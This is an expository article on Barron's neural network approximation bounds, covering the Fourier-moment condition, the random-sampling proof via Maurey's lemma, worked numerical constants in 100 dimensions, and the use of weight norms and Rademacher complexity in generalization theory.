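# Barron's approximation bounds for neural networks and their use as a complexity measure in generalization theory

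## Networks, two kinds of error, and the purpose of a complexity measure

Barron's approximation bounds are theorems about how closely a simple neural network can match a function of many variables. The statistician Andrew Barron published the best known of them in 1993. It bounds the error of the best network of a given size using one number, which measures how strongly the target function oscillates. The bound shrinks as the network grows, at a rate that does not depend on the number of variables. Later researchers replaced Barron's number with others computed from the network's weights, and used them to bound how well a trained network predicts data outside its training set. The subject uses terms from both approximation theory and statistical learning theory.

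### One-hidden-layer networks

A one-hidden-layer network takes an input $x$ made of $d$ numbers and computes

$$f_m(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Each of the $m$ terms contains one neuron, which computes a weighted sum $w_j\cdot x$ of the inputs, adds a number $b_j$ (the bias), and applies a fixed function $\sigma$ (the activation). The network adds up the neurons' outputs with the outer weights $a_j$. The number $m$ is the width, and the network has $(d+2)m$ adjustable parameters. Many papers call this a shallow network, or a two-layer network because they count the final sum as a layer.

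A sigmoidal activation function tends to 0 as $z \to -\infty$ and to 1 as $z \to \infty$. Examples are the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is smooth, and the step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at $z=0$. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), common in modern networks, is $\max(0,z)$. It grows without limit, so it is not sigmoidal, but the difference $\max(0,z)-\max(0,z-1)$ rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Two ReLU neurons can therefore form one sigmoidal neuron, so any approximation theorem that covers every continuous sigmoidal activation also covers ReLU networks of twice the width.

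### The theorems of 1989

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that networks with any continuous sigmoidal activation are dense in the continuous functions on the cube $[0,1]^d$. That is, for every continuous target $f$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, some network $f_m$ satisfies $|f_m(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ at every point $x$ of the cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result for arbitrary "squashing" functions (nondecreasing sigmoidal functions) and for a wider class of targets, the Borel measurable functions, which include practically any function one can write down.

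Cybenko argued by contradiction. Suppose networks cannot approximate some continuous function arbitrarily well. Standard theorems of functional analysis then give a nonzero signed measure, like positive and negative charge spread over the cube, against which every neuron integrates to zero. Scaling up a neuron's inner weights sharpens its sigmoid into a step, so the total charge on every half-space must also be zero. Only the zero measure has that property, which contradicts the measure being nonzero. The proof never constructs a network, so it doesn't show how many neurons are needed.

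Cybenko acknowledged that his theorem puts no limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights. At the end of the paper, he wrote that he suspected most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

### The curse of dimensionality

A grid illustrates the reason for the suspicion. Recording a function of $d$ variables at 10 values per variable takes $10^d$ points, which is 100 points for two variables and ten billion for ten. For a hundred variables it is $10^{100}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a thumbnail image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables.

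Some proofs of universality work this way. One, described by Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, cuts the cube into cells of side $\delta$ and reproduces the target cell by cell, using a ReLU network with two hidden layers and on the order of $(1/\delta)^d$ neurons. Better constructions have the same problem. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives an error of order $P^{-1/d}$ for networks with $P$ parameters when only a limit on the target's slope is known. Halving the error then multiplies the number of parameters by $2^d$, which is 4 for two variables, 1,024 for ten and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Such exponential growth, in parameters or in training examples, is called the curse of dimensionality.

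The way out is to ask for less than all functions with bounded slope. Barron's restriction concerns oscillation, and its language is the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a superposition of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector $\omega$. The direction of $\omega$ is the direction in which the wave travels, its length $|\omega|$ is how rapidly the wave oscillates, and the size of the transform, $|\tilde f(\omega)|$, is how much of that wave the function contains. A slowly varying function has nearly all of its transform at short $\omega$, while sharp ripples put some of it far out. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, condensed this into the Fourier moment

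$$C_f=\int |\omega|\,|\tilde f(\omega)|\,d\omega ,$$

an average frequency weighted by the size of the transform. For $\cos(x)$ it equals 1. For $\cos(x)+0.1\cos(30x)$ it equals $1+3=4$, so a ripple a tenth as high as the main wave contributes three times as much. Multiplying by frequency is the Fourier counterpart of differentiating, which is why a ripple that is low but steep weighs so heavily.

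### Features fixed in advance and features fitted to the data

An older alternative to networks is to choose a list of functions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$, called features, and approximate a target function by a sum $\sum_j c_j\phi_j(x)$, fitting only the coefficients $c_j$. Polynomial approximation works this way, with products of powers of the variables as features. The list grows quickly with the number of variables. In 100 variables, there are 176,851 such products of degree three or less.

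A kernel method also uses fixed features, but only through the function $K(x,x')=\sum_j\phi_j(x)\phi_j(x')$, which measures how similar two inputs are. Its prediction is $\sum_i\alpha_iK(x,x_i)$, with one coefficient $\alpha_i$ for each training input $x_i$. Because the features are never computed individually, there can be infinitely many of them. The user still chooses $K$ before seeing the data, and the fit is still linear in the coefficients.

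Training a network also adjusts the inner weights $w_j$ and $b_j$, so the features themselves change. Suppose the target is a single step, equal to 1 where $u\cdot x>0$ and 0 elsewhere, with $u$ an unknown direction in a space of 100 variables. One step neuron with $w=u$ matches it exactly. A fixed list of features must approximate the step for every possible $u$, and the number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with $d$. Barron made a version of this comparison precise in 1993 and found that fitted features have the advantage when there are three or more variables.

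Adjusting the inner weights makes the fitting problem nonlinear. Finding the coefficients of fixed features by least squares is a routine calculation, but in 1993 there was no known algorithm that provably finds good inner weights in a reasonable time for Barron's functions, as he acknowledged in the paper.

### Where the error of a trained network comes from

So far the target has been a known function. In practice one has $n$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$, assumed to be drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and a loss $\ell$ that scores each prediction. The risk $R(f)$ is the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. The training error $\hat R(f)$ is the average loss on the $n$ examples. The generalization gap is the difference $R(f)-\hat R(f)$.

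Let $f^*$ be the best predictor of all, $f_F$ the best one in a given family $F$ of networks, $\hat f$ the member of $F$ with the lowest training error, and $\tilde f$ the network that training really returns. Léon Bottou, in lecture slides on large-scale learning, splits the excess risk into three parts:

$$R(\tilde f)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_F)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f)-R(\hat f)}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

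Approximation error comes from the limits of the family, estimation error from having finitely many examples, and optimization error from stopping short of the lowest training error. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, found that small problems involve the usual trade-off between approximation and estimation error, while in large problems the trade-off also involves the amount of computation. Most of the theory around Barron's bound leaves out optimization error.

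Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, describes a trade-off: more neurons bring the family of networks closer to the target, but they also make the parameters harder to estimate from a moderate sample. For example, put $m$ step neurons at the positions $0,1/m,2/m,\dots$ on the interval from 0 to 1, so that the network is constant on each of $m$ pieces. If the slope of the target never exceeds 1 in magnitude, some such network stays within $1/m$ of it, and the squared approximation error is at most $1/m^2$. Now suppose there are 1,000 evenly spread examples whose $y$ values carry noise of variance 1. The best fit sets each piece to the average of its $1000/m$ examples, and the noise in that average has variance $m/1000$.

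| Neurons $m$ | Approximation error (at most) | Estimation error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.252 |
| 13 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thirteen neurons are about right here. With two the staircase is too coarse, and with a hundred it mostly follows the noise.

### Rademacher complexity

A bound on the generalization gap also bounds the estimation error. Suppose that no network in $F$ has a gap larger than $G$ in either direction. Then, as Petersen and Zech show,

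$$R(\hat f)\le\hat R(\hat f)+G\le\hat R(f_F)+G\le R(f_F)+2G,$$

where the middle step holds because $\hat f$ has the lowest training error in the family. The estimation error is at most $2G$. For a single network chosen before the data arrive, the gap is small by the law of large numbers. The trouble is that training picks $\hat f$ after looking at the data, and in a rich family some member is likely to match the examples by luck.

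Rademacher complexity measures that luck. Attach to each training input a random sign $s_i$, plus or minus 1 with equal chance, and ask how well the best member of the family lines up with the signs:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(F)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

Take two inputs, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, and the family of lines $f(x)=wx$ with $|w|\le B$. For given signs $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best line scores $B\,|s_1+2s_2|/2$, which is $3B/2$ when the signs agree and $B/2$ when they differ, so the average is $B$. A family with only one function has an average of 0, because its scores for opposite sign patterns cancel. The family of all functions with values between $-1$ and $1$ has an average of 1, since for every sign pattern, some member matches it.

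By a standard theorem, the largest gap $R(f)-\hat R(f)$ in the family is, on average over training sets, at most twice the average Rademacher complexity of the losses $\ell(f(x),y)$. The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second set of the same size. Swapping a pair of examples between the sets flips the sign of the difference in their losses but changes nothing on average, so the signs can be chosen at random. Each set then contributes one Rademacher complexity, which gives the factor 2. If the slope of the loss in $f(x)$ is at most 1 in absolute value, the bound also holds with the complexity of $F$ in place of that of the losses.

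The lines also show how the complexity depends on $n$. Let the inputs $x_i$ and the weights $w$ be vectors with $d$ entries, where $|x_i|\le1$ and $|w|\le B$. The best score is $B\,|\sum_i s_ix_i|/n$. The average of $|\sum_i s_ix_i|^2$ is $\sum_i|x_i|^2\le n$, so the complexity is at most $B/\sqrt n$. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters, $d$.

### Why counting parameters fails

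For a network with $P$ parameters and $n$ training examples, classical bounds limit the generalization gap to roughly $\sqrt{P/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. When $P$ exceeds $n$ and the loss lies between 0 and 1, such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but larger than the largest possible error. Yet networks with more parameters than examples, called over-parameterized networks, are common. Petersen and Zech compare well-known image classifiers trained on the 1.2 million ImageNet competition images. All of them have more parameters than training images, the largest about a thousand times more, and they classify new images well.

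With almost any non-polynomial activation, a network with $m$ neurons and an added constant can pass through any $m+1$ points with distinct inputs. So when $m\ge n-1$, networks of this width can produce every pattern of signs on the $n$ sample points, and with outputs clipped to $[-1,1]$ their Rademacher complexity is 1, the maximum. An argument that treats all networks of this width alike therefore cannot guarantee a small generalization gap.

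The parameter count can also understate complexity. The rule that outputs 1 where $\sin(wx)\ge0$ and 0 elsewhere has a single parameter, $w$. Yet for any $n$, there are $n$ points that the rule can label with 0s and 1s in every possible way as $w$ varies.

An experiment in the same book suggests measuring the size of the coefficients instead. Petersen and Zech fitted 18 points on a smooth curve with sums of randomly drawn fixed functions. Fifteen functions gave a good fit. With 18, the sum passed through every point but swung erratically between them. With 40, it also passed through every point, and it looked closer to the curve than any of the smaller fits. Forty coefficients and 18 equations allow infinitely many exact solutions, and Petersen and Zech took the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. That sum cannot be larger than it was with 18 functions, even though the number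 of coefficients more than doubled, because the earlier solution, padded with zeros, is one of the candidates.

Bounding the size of the weights can limit the complexity of networks, as bounding the slope did for lines. On the inputs 1 and 2, consider all networks $\sum_j a_j\max(0,w_jx)$ with $\sum_j|a_j||w_j|\le B$, a sum known as the path norm. For positive $x$, every such network is a line with slope between $-B$ and $B$, so the Rademacher complexity is again $B$, regardless of the number of neurons.

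Independence from width is not enough to make a complexity measure useful. Networks with a small value of the measure must also have a generalization gap that shrinks as the sample size $n$ grows. They must approximate the functions people want to learn well, since otherwise the reduction in estimation error is offset by approximation error. Finally, training must find such networks, or the guarantee will not apply to the networks it produces.

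Five kinds of evidence bear on these demands. Existence proofs, such as Barron's 1993 theorem, show that a small, accurate network exists but give no practical way to find it. Risk bounds turn a limit on the number or size of the weights into a limit on the error on new data, usually for a network that minimizes the training error exactly or with a penalty. Lower bounds identify targets on which every method of some type does badly, which restricts how far the other theorems can improve. Analyses of training examine whether gradient descent, the usual procedure of repeated small corrections, reaches these networks. Empirical studies compute the norms of trained networks and compare the resulting bounds with the networks' actual errors.

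## Barron's 1993 theorem, an existence proof by random sampling

Barron's theorem applies to functions that one can write as a superposition of waves,

$$f(x)=\int e^{i\omega\cdot x}\,\tilde f(\omega)\,d\omega .$$

The size of the complex number $\tilde f(\omega)$ is the strength of the wave, and its angle $\theta(\omega)$ is the phase, which fixes where the crests lie. The bound depends on $f$ only through the Fourier moment

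$$C_f=\int|\omega|\,|\tilde f(\omega)|\,d\omega ,$$

whose value depends on where one puts the factors of $2\pi$. Many textbooks define the transform without the factor $(2\pi)^{-d}$ that the formula for $f$ requires. Computing $C_f$ from such a transform inflates it by $(2\pi)^d$, which is about $10^{80}$ for 100 variables.

Differentiating $f$ multiplies each wave by $i\omega$, so $C_f$ is also the integral of the magnitude of the gradient's Fourier transform. A function with finite $C_f$ therefore has a continuous gradient, whose length never exceeds $C_f$. But a function can have a small gradient everywhere and still have a very large $C_f$.

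### The theorem

Suppose $C_f$ is finite. Let $\sigma$ be any sigmoidal activation, and let $\mu$ be any probability distribution on the ball of radius $r$ around the origin. Then for every $m\ge1$ there is a network

$$f_m(x)=f(0)+\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \int \big(f(x)-f_m(x)\big)^2\mu(dx)\le\frac{(2rC_f)^2}{m}.$$

The outer weights of this network satisfy $\sum_j|a_j|\le 2rC_f$, and the added constant $f(0)$ requires at most one more neuron. The left side is the mean squared error for inputs drawn from $\mu$.

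The bound does not depend on $\mu$, though the network may. If $\mu$ is the distribution that produces the data, the bound limits the approximation error. If $\mu$ puts equal weight on $n$ training inputs, the bound limits the training error of the best network with $m$ neurons, provided the $y$ values equal $f$ at those inputs. The target $f$ needs some smoothness because the bound must hold for every $\mu$. Lee, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions*, point out that $\mu$ could otherwise concentrate where $f$ is rough.

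For domains other than balls, Barron replaced $r|\omega|$ in the moment with the largest value of $|\omega\cdot x|$ on the domain $B$. The bound is then $(2C_{f,B})^2/m$, where $C_{f,B}$ is the resulting integral. For a ball of radius $r$, $C_{f,B}=rC_f$.

### The proof

It is enough to treat the unit ball, because the function $f(rx)$ on the unit ball has Fourier moment $C = rC_f$.

The proof starts by turning $f$ into an average of cosines. Subtract $f(0)$ from the wave formula and keep the real part, which changes nothing because $f$ is real:

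$$f(x)-f(0)=\int\big[\cos(\omega\cdot x+\theta(\omega))-\cos\theta(\omega)\big]\,|\tilde f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

Now multiply and divide by $|\omega|/C$. The integral becomes

$$f(x)-f(0)=\int g_\omega(x)\,\Lambda(d\omega),\qquad g_\omega(x)=\frac{C}{|\omega|}\big[\cos(\omega\cdot x+\theta(\omega))-\cos\theta(\omega)\big],\qquad \Lambda(d\omega)=\frac{|\omega|\,|\tilde f(\omega)|\,d\omega}{C}.$$

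The weights in $\Lambda$ are nonnegative and sum to 1, so $\Lambda$ is a probability distribution over frequencies, and $f-f(0)$ is the average of $g_\omega$ over $\omega$ drawn from $\Lambda$. Each $g_\omega$ depends on $x$ only through $\omega\cdot x$, which makes it a ridge function, constant in every direction perpendicular to $\omega$. Dividing by $|\omega|$ gives high-frequency waves a small amplitude, so no $g_\omega$ has a slope above $C$.

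For example, $f(x)=\cos(x)+0.1\cos(30x)$ has Fourier moment 4. $\Lambda$ gives frequency 1 probability 1/4 and frequency 30 probability 3/4. The corresponding functions are $4(\cos x-1)$ and $\tfrac{4}{30}(\cos 30x-1)$, and their average under these probabilities is $f(x)-f(0)$.

Next, step functions replace the cosines. Put $z=\omega\cdot x/|\omega|$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$ on the unit ball, and regard $g_\omega$ as a function $h(z)$ with $h(0)=0$. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into $k$ equal pieces, and at each cut add a step whose height is the change in $h$ over the preceding piece. The sum of these steps follows $h$ to within a multiple of $C/k$. Since the slope of $h$ is at most $C$, the absolute values of the heights add up to at most $C$ for every $k$. The same construction on the interval from $-1$ to 0, with steps facing the other way, adds at most another $C$ to this total.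 So each cosine is a limit of sums of steps whose heights total at most $2C$ in absolute value. Dividing these absolute values by $2C$ gives probabilities, with any remaining probability assigned to the zero function. The sum is then an average of functions of the form $\pm2C\,\mathrm{step}(u\cdot x-t)$ with $|u|=1$, together with the zero function. In the example, the cosine of frequency 30 rises and falls by about 5.1 in total between $-1$ and 1, within the limit of 8.

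The factor $|\omega|$ appears in the Fourier moment because building a wave out of steps requires a total height proportional to the wave's amplitude times its frequency. If the neurons computed cosines, the sum of the amplitudes would be enough, and a function class of this kind had already appeared in work by the mathematician Lee Jones.

Sigmoids then replace the steps. The function $\sigma(s(u\cdot x-t))$ approaches the step as the steepness $s$ grows. For the logistic curve with $s=100$, the two differ by less than 0.00005 at any point more than 0.1 from the threshold. Exactly at the threshold they may disagree for every $s$, which would matter if $\mu$ put positive probability on the plane $u\cdot x=t$. For a given $u$, this happens for only countably many thresholds $t$, so they can all be avoided. Barron thanked Eduardo Sontag for noticing that the proof needs this precaution. This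 version of the theorem puts no upper limit on the steepness, but the same paper also contains one with limited inner weights and an additional error term.

The argument so far shows that $f-f(0)$ is a limit of averages of neurons, but these averages may contain any number of neurons. The last step reduces that number to $m$, using a lemma that Bernard Maurey proved but never published. The lemma became known through Pisier's *Remarques sur un résultat non publié de B. Maurey* (1981).

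Let $\|g\|^2=\int g^2\,d\mu$, and let $G$ be a set of functions with $\|g\|\le b$. Suppose $f^*=\sum_k\gamma_kg_k$ is an average of many members of $G$, with probabilities $\gamma_k$. Draw $m$ functions $g_1,\dots,g_m$ from the list independently, picking $g_k$ with probability $\gamma_k$ each time, and let their plain average be the approximation. Repeats are allowed. The expected squared error is

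$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|f^*-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m g_i\Big\|^2=\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}\|f^*-g_i\|^2+\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}\langle f^*-g_i,\,f^*-g_j\rangle .$$

Every term in the double sum is zero, because the draws are independent and each has mean $f^*$. The $m$ terms in the single sum are equal, and each is the variance of one draw, $\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2-\|f^*\|^2\le b^2$. So the expected squared error is at most $b^2/m$. At least one sample of $m$ draws must therefore have squared error at most $b^2/m$, and this sample gives the network. Neither the number of terms in the original average nor the input dimension appears in the bound. Similarly, the precision of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country.

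In Barron's application the functions are $\pm2C\,\mathrm{step}(u\cdot x-t)$, so $b=2C$ and the bound is $(2C)^2/m=(2rC_f)^2/m$. Replacing the steps with steep sigmoids adds an arbitrarily small error. The bound still holds because the exact constant in the lemma is $b^2-\|f^*\|^2$, which is smaller than $b^2$ unless the target is constant.

The proof constructs each neuron at random. It draws a frequency $\omega$ from $\Lambda$ and a threshold $t$ between $-1$ and $1$, favoring places where the cosine is steep, then puts a step at $t$, upward or downward according to the slope. The network is the average of $m$ such draws. Sampling this way requires knowing $\tilde f$, and hence the target, so the proof shows that a good network exists but doesn't help find it from examples.

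### What Barron added to earlier work

The rate $1/m$ for averages in this abstract setting was already known. Jones (1992), in *A Simple Lemma on Greedy Approximation in Hilbert Space*, had proved that one can also reach it by adding one function at a time, each chosen to reduce the remaining error, and applied the result to neural networks. Barron recounts in his acknowledgments that he and Jones together saw that a proof was still missing that the target belongs to the limits of averages of sigmoids with a fixed maximum height. Barron proved this by passing from waves to steps to sigmoids. Richard Dudley pointed him to Pisier's paper. Kai-Yeung Siu and Jehoshua Bruck independently developed a similar probabilistic argument for functions of bits.

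Two improvements to the bound are known. In one, described in a note added in proof, Barron divides the bound by 4 by subtracting 1/2 from a sigmoid that takes values from 0 to 1, so that its values lie between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. The network's constant term offsets the shift, so $b$ falls from $2C$ to $C$ and the bound becomes $(rC_f)^2/m$.

The other improvement is a faster rate. In one dimension, evenly spaced steps do better than random ones, with a squared error of at most $(rC_f/m)^2$. For $\cos(x)+0.1\cos(30x)$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1, this bound is 0.0016 with 100 neurons, while the sharpened random-sampling bound is 0.16. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that Makovoz (1996) extended this advantage to every dimension, with a squared error of order $m^{-1-1/d}$. The gain shrinks quickly as $d$ grows. With 100 variables and a million neurons, the additional factor $m^{-1/d}$ is 0.87.

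### The constant for a Gaussian

For the bell-shaped function $f(x)=e^{-|x|^2/2}$, the Fourier transform is $(2\pi)^{-d/2}e^{-|\omega|^2/2}$, which is the probability density of a standard normal vector. So $C_f$ is the average length of such a vector. The average squared length is $d$, one for each coordinate, and the average length cannot exceed the square root of that, so

$$C_f\le\sqrt d,\qquad \int(f-f_m)^2\,d\mu\le\frac{4r^2d}{m}.$$

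With $d=100$ and $r=1$, the bound is $400/m$, which falls to 0.01 at 40,000 neurons. But a standard normal input in 100 variables typically has length 10, and a ball of that radius raises the bound to $40{,}000/m$. Reducing the bound to 0.01 then takes 4 million neurons, or 408 million parameters. The sharpened constant reduces this to 1 million neurons. Both neuron counts are far smaller than the $10^{100}$ points of a grid, but still large for approximating a single bump.

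The rate $1/m$ is the same in every dimension, so doubling the number of neurons always halves the bound. But the constant $(2rC_f)^2$ here grows in proportion to $d$ when $r$ is fixed, and to $d^2$ when $r$ grows like the typical length of a normally distributed input.

The bound can also be far above the true error. On the unit ball the Gaussian lies between 0.61 and 1, so the constant function 0.8 has a squared error below 0.04, and the bound $400/m$ drops below 0.04 only when there are more than 10,000 neurons. For standard normal inputs in 100 variables, the Gaussian's value at a typical input is about $e^{-50}$, and the zero function has a mean squared error of $3^{-50}$, roughly $10^{-24}$. The figure of 4 million neurons is so large because the bound covers every distribution on the ball, including those that put half of the inputs near the center and half far from it.

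A Gaussian as wide as the data is a fairer test. Stretching a function by a factor $s$ divides its Fourier moment by $s$, so $e^{-|x|^2/(2d)}$ has a Fourier moment of at most 1, and the bound on the ball of radius $\sqrt d$ is $4d/m$. This function equals about 0.61 at a typical normal input, instead of almost zero, and 40,000 neurons give a bound of 0.01 when $d=100$. Barron extended the idea to infinitely many coordinates by letting the input be an entire signal $x(t)$ over a time interval. For a Gaussian function of the signal, with the analogous scaling, the Fourier moment is again at most 1 and the bound on the unit ball is $4/m$.

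The bound also depends on the shape of the domain. The cube $[-1,1]^{100}$ fits into a ball of radius 10, which gives the unstretched Gaussian a bound of $40{,}000/m$. Applying the formula for $C_{f,B}$ to the cube itself replaces $r|\omega|$ by the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of $\omega$. This sum averages about 80, which lowers the bound to about $25{,}500/m$.

### Functions with a moderate Fourier moment

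Barron listed eighteen properties and examples. Several explain how moderate values of $C_f$ arise in many variables.

The calculation for the Gaussian works for every positive definite function, meaning a function whose Fourier transform is nowhere negative. Such functions are common as models of correlation between points in space. For them, $\int\tilde f\,d\omega=f(0)$ and $\int|\omega|^2\tilde f\,d\omega=-\nabla^2f(0)$, where $\nabla^2f$ is the sum of the $d$ second derivatives. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

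$$C_f\le\sqrt{-f(0)\,\nabla^2f(0)} .$$

The function's behavior at the origin alone controls the integral. Since $\nabla^2f(0)$ is a sum of $d$ second derivatives, the integral is typically of order $\sqrt d$ if each of them is moderate.

A ridge function $g(u\cdot x)$ with $|u|=1$ has the same Fourier moment as the one-variable function $g$ in any number of dimensions, because its frequency vectors are all parallel to $u$. For a single logistic neuron $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$, the moment is $|w|/4$.

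One can combine such pieces. Shifting a function leaves $C_f$ unchanged, and the moment of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the moments times the absolute weights. A logistic network thus has a Fourier moment of at most a quarter of its path norm, $\sum_j|a_j||w_j|$. Products require a second number, the total strength $A_f=\int|\tilde f|\,d\omega$. If $f$ and $g$ have finite values of both, then

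$$A_{fg}\le A_fA_g,\qquad C_{fg}\le A_fC_g+A_gC_f .$$

These rules extend to powers, and so to polynomials and convergent power series of a function. Barron argued that the class suits science and engineering because people in those fields often build functions from simpler ones by such operations.

The product rule's bound can grow exponentially with the number of factors, even when each factor has modest constants. The 100-variable Gaussian is a product of 100 one-variable Gaussians, each with $A=1$ and $C\approx0.8$, so the rule bounds its $C$ by about 80, which is looser than the true value of 10 but still manageable. If each factor had $A=1.1$ instead, the bound would be about 12,500 ($1.1^{99}$) times larger.

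The theorem also applies to functions of bits, which have no derivatives. On inputs made of zeros and ones, every function is a weighted sum of waves. Each wave has its own set of bits, and equals 1 when an even number of them are ones and $-1$ otherwise. If $L(f)$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, then $C_{f,B}\le\pi d\,L(f)$. Parity, which is whether the total number of ones is even, is a single wave, so $L=1$. Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour proved that if a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about single bits, computes a function, then $L$ is at most the number of nodes in the tree. Siu and Bruck found $L=d+1$ for the comparison of two $d$-bit integers, and for each bit of their sum. In all of these cases, a number of neurons polynomial in $d$ is enough for any given accuracy.

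Polynomial need not mean small. For 100 input variables, the unimproved bound $(2C_{f,B})^2/m$ reaches 0.01 at the following sizes.

| Function of 100 variables | Domain | $C_{f,B}$ (at most) | Neurons for a bound of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine ridge function $\cos(u\cdot x)$, $\lvert u\rvert=1$ | Unit ball | 1 | 400 |
| Gaussian $e^{-\lvert x\rvert^2/2}$ | Unit ball | 10 | 40,000 |
| Parity | 100 bits | 314 | 39 million |
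| Decision tree with 15 nodes | 100 bits | 4,712 | 8.9 billion |
| Comparison of two 50-bit integers | 100 bits | 16,022 | 103 billion |

Much smaller networks exist for some of these. Parity depends only on the number of ones, which takes 101 values, and 100 step neurons reproduce it exactly by switching the output each time that number increases by one. One step neuron compares two integers exactly by weighting each bit by its place value, positive for one integer and negative for the other. These inner weights reach $2^{49}$, which the theorem permits because it puts no limit on them.

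### Radial functions

Functions that depend only on the distance $|x|$ from the center are usually much worse. The Fourier transform of such a function depends only on $\rho=|\omega|$. Adding up all frequencies of the same length gives

$$C_f=S_d\int_0^\infty\rho^{d}\,|\tilde f(\rho)|\,d\rho ,$$

where $S_d$ is the surface area of the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. Because of the factor $\rho^d$, Barron expected most radial functions to have a Fourier moment exponentially large in $d$, with the Gaussian as an exception.

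A slight change to the Gaussian removes the exception. Consider $f(x)=e^{-|x|^2/2}\cos(|x|^2/2)$, which falls from 1 at the center to $-0.07$ and then returns to zero, with a slope that never exceeds 0.9. This function is the real part of a Gaussian with a complex width, so its Fourier transform can be computed exactly. The absolute value of the complex Gaussian's transform integrates to $2^{d/4}$, against 1 for the ordinary Gaussian. The Fourier components nearly cancel when summed, which is why $f$ never exceeds 1, but $C_f$ is an integral of absolute values, so the cancellation does not reduce it. For 100 variables, $C_f$ is about 300 million, and the bound on the unit ball is about $4\times10^{17}/m$, which is too large to be useful in practice.

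Barron's simple remedy is to add the squares $x_1^2,\dots,x_d^2$ to the inputs. In the enlarged space, $|x|^2$ is a weighted sum of inputs, so a function of $|x|^2$ becomes a ridge function with a moment of order $\sqrt d$. The neurons now respond to ellipsoids instead of half-spaces. This helps when one suspects that distance from a center matters, but the theorem does not provide that knowledge about the target.

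### Ordinary smoothness and the extension outside the ball

Derivatives do guarantee that $C_f$ is finite if there are enough of them. Barron proved that a function with continuous partial derivatives of order $s=\lfloor d/2\rfloor+2$ has a finite moment on every ball. The proof first modifies the function so that it vanishes far from the ball. It then splits $|\omega||\tilde f(\omega)|$ into two factors, one of which is $(1+|\omega|^{2k})^{-1/2}$ with $k=s-1$, and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

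$$C_f\le\Big(\int\frac{d\omega}{1+|\omega|^{2k}}\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\int|\tilde f(\omega)|^2\big(|\omega|^2+|\omega|^{2s}\big)\,d\omega\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The left integral is finite only if $2k>d$, because the volume of frequency space at distance $\rho$ grows like $\rho^{d-1}$. This is why about $d/2$ derivatives are required. The right integral is a sum over all partial derivatives of order $s$, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. For 100 variables, $s$ is 52, and a function has roughly $10^{41}$ partial derivatives of that order. Their sum can be extremely large even when each one is modest.

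*Lower Bounds for the MMSE via Neural Network Estimation* (2021), a paper on privacy, gives an explicit bound of this type for functions with $d+2$ continuous derivatives, and the bound grows exponentially with $d$. Petersen and Zech note that with $d/2+2$ square-integrable derivatives, sums of fixed piecewise polynomials also reach a squared error of order $1/m$, though possibly with constants exponential in $d$. They conclude that a finite Fourier moment is in effect a smoothness condition that becomes stricter as the number of variables grows, and that this explains how the rate can stay the same.

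The explanation is right about the size of the class, but members of the class need not have many derivatives. A ridge function $g(u\cdot x)$ can have a finite Fourier moment in a thousand variables when $g$ has only two continuous derivatives. Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, accepts that such functions escape the curse if one measures smoothness by derivatives, but argues that derivatives are the wrong measure. Schavemaker splits functions into spherical harmonics, the basic patterns of variation on a sphere, and defines a type of smoothness adapted to one-hidden-layer networks. Every function with a finite Fourier moment has this smoothness. On this view, the functions escape the curse only because the usual definition of smoothness misses what they have in common. The theorem still holds, but it still requires the target to belong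 to a class that makes up an ever smaller part of all functions with bounded slope as $d$ increases.

If a target $f$ is defined only on a ball $B$, it must be extended beyond $B$, because the Fourier transform requires values everywhere. The theorem holds for any extension, and a smaller moment gives a better bound, so $C_{f,B}$ should be the infimum of the moment over all extensions.

The moment of $f(x)=x$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1 depends strongly on how the function is extended beyond the interval. If it continues as a straight line, it has no Fourier representation of the required kind. If it repeats periodically, it jumps, and the moment is infinite. Barron let the slope fall linearly from 1 to 0 over a distance $b$ on either side of the interval. His formula gives a moment of about 2.2 for $b=0.1$ and 1.27 for $b=2$, and the value approaches 1 as $b$ grows. No extension has a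 moment below 1, because the moment is never smaller than the steepest slope. Since the bound contains the square of the moment, it calls for about three times as many neurons with $b=0.1$ as with $b=2$.

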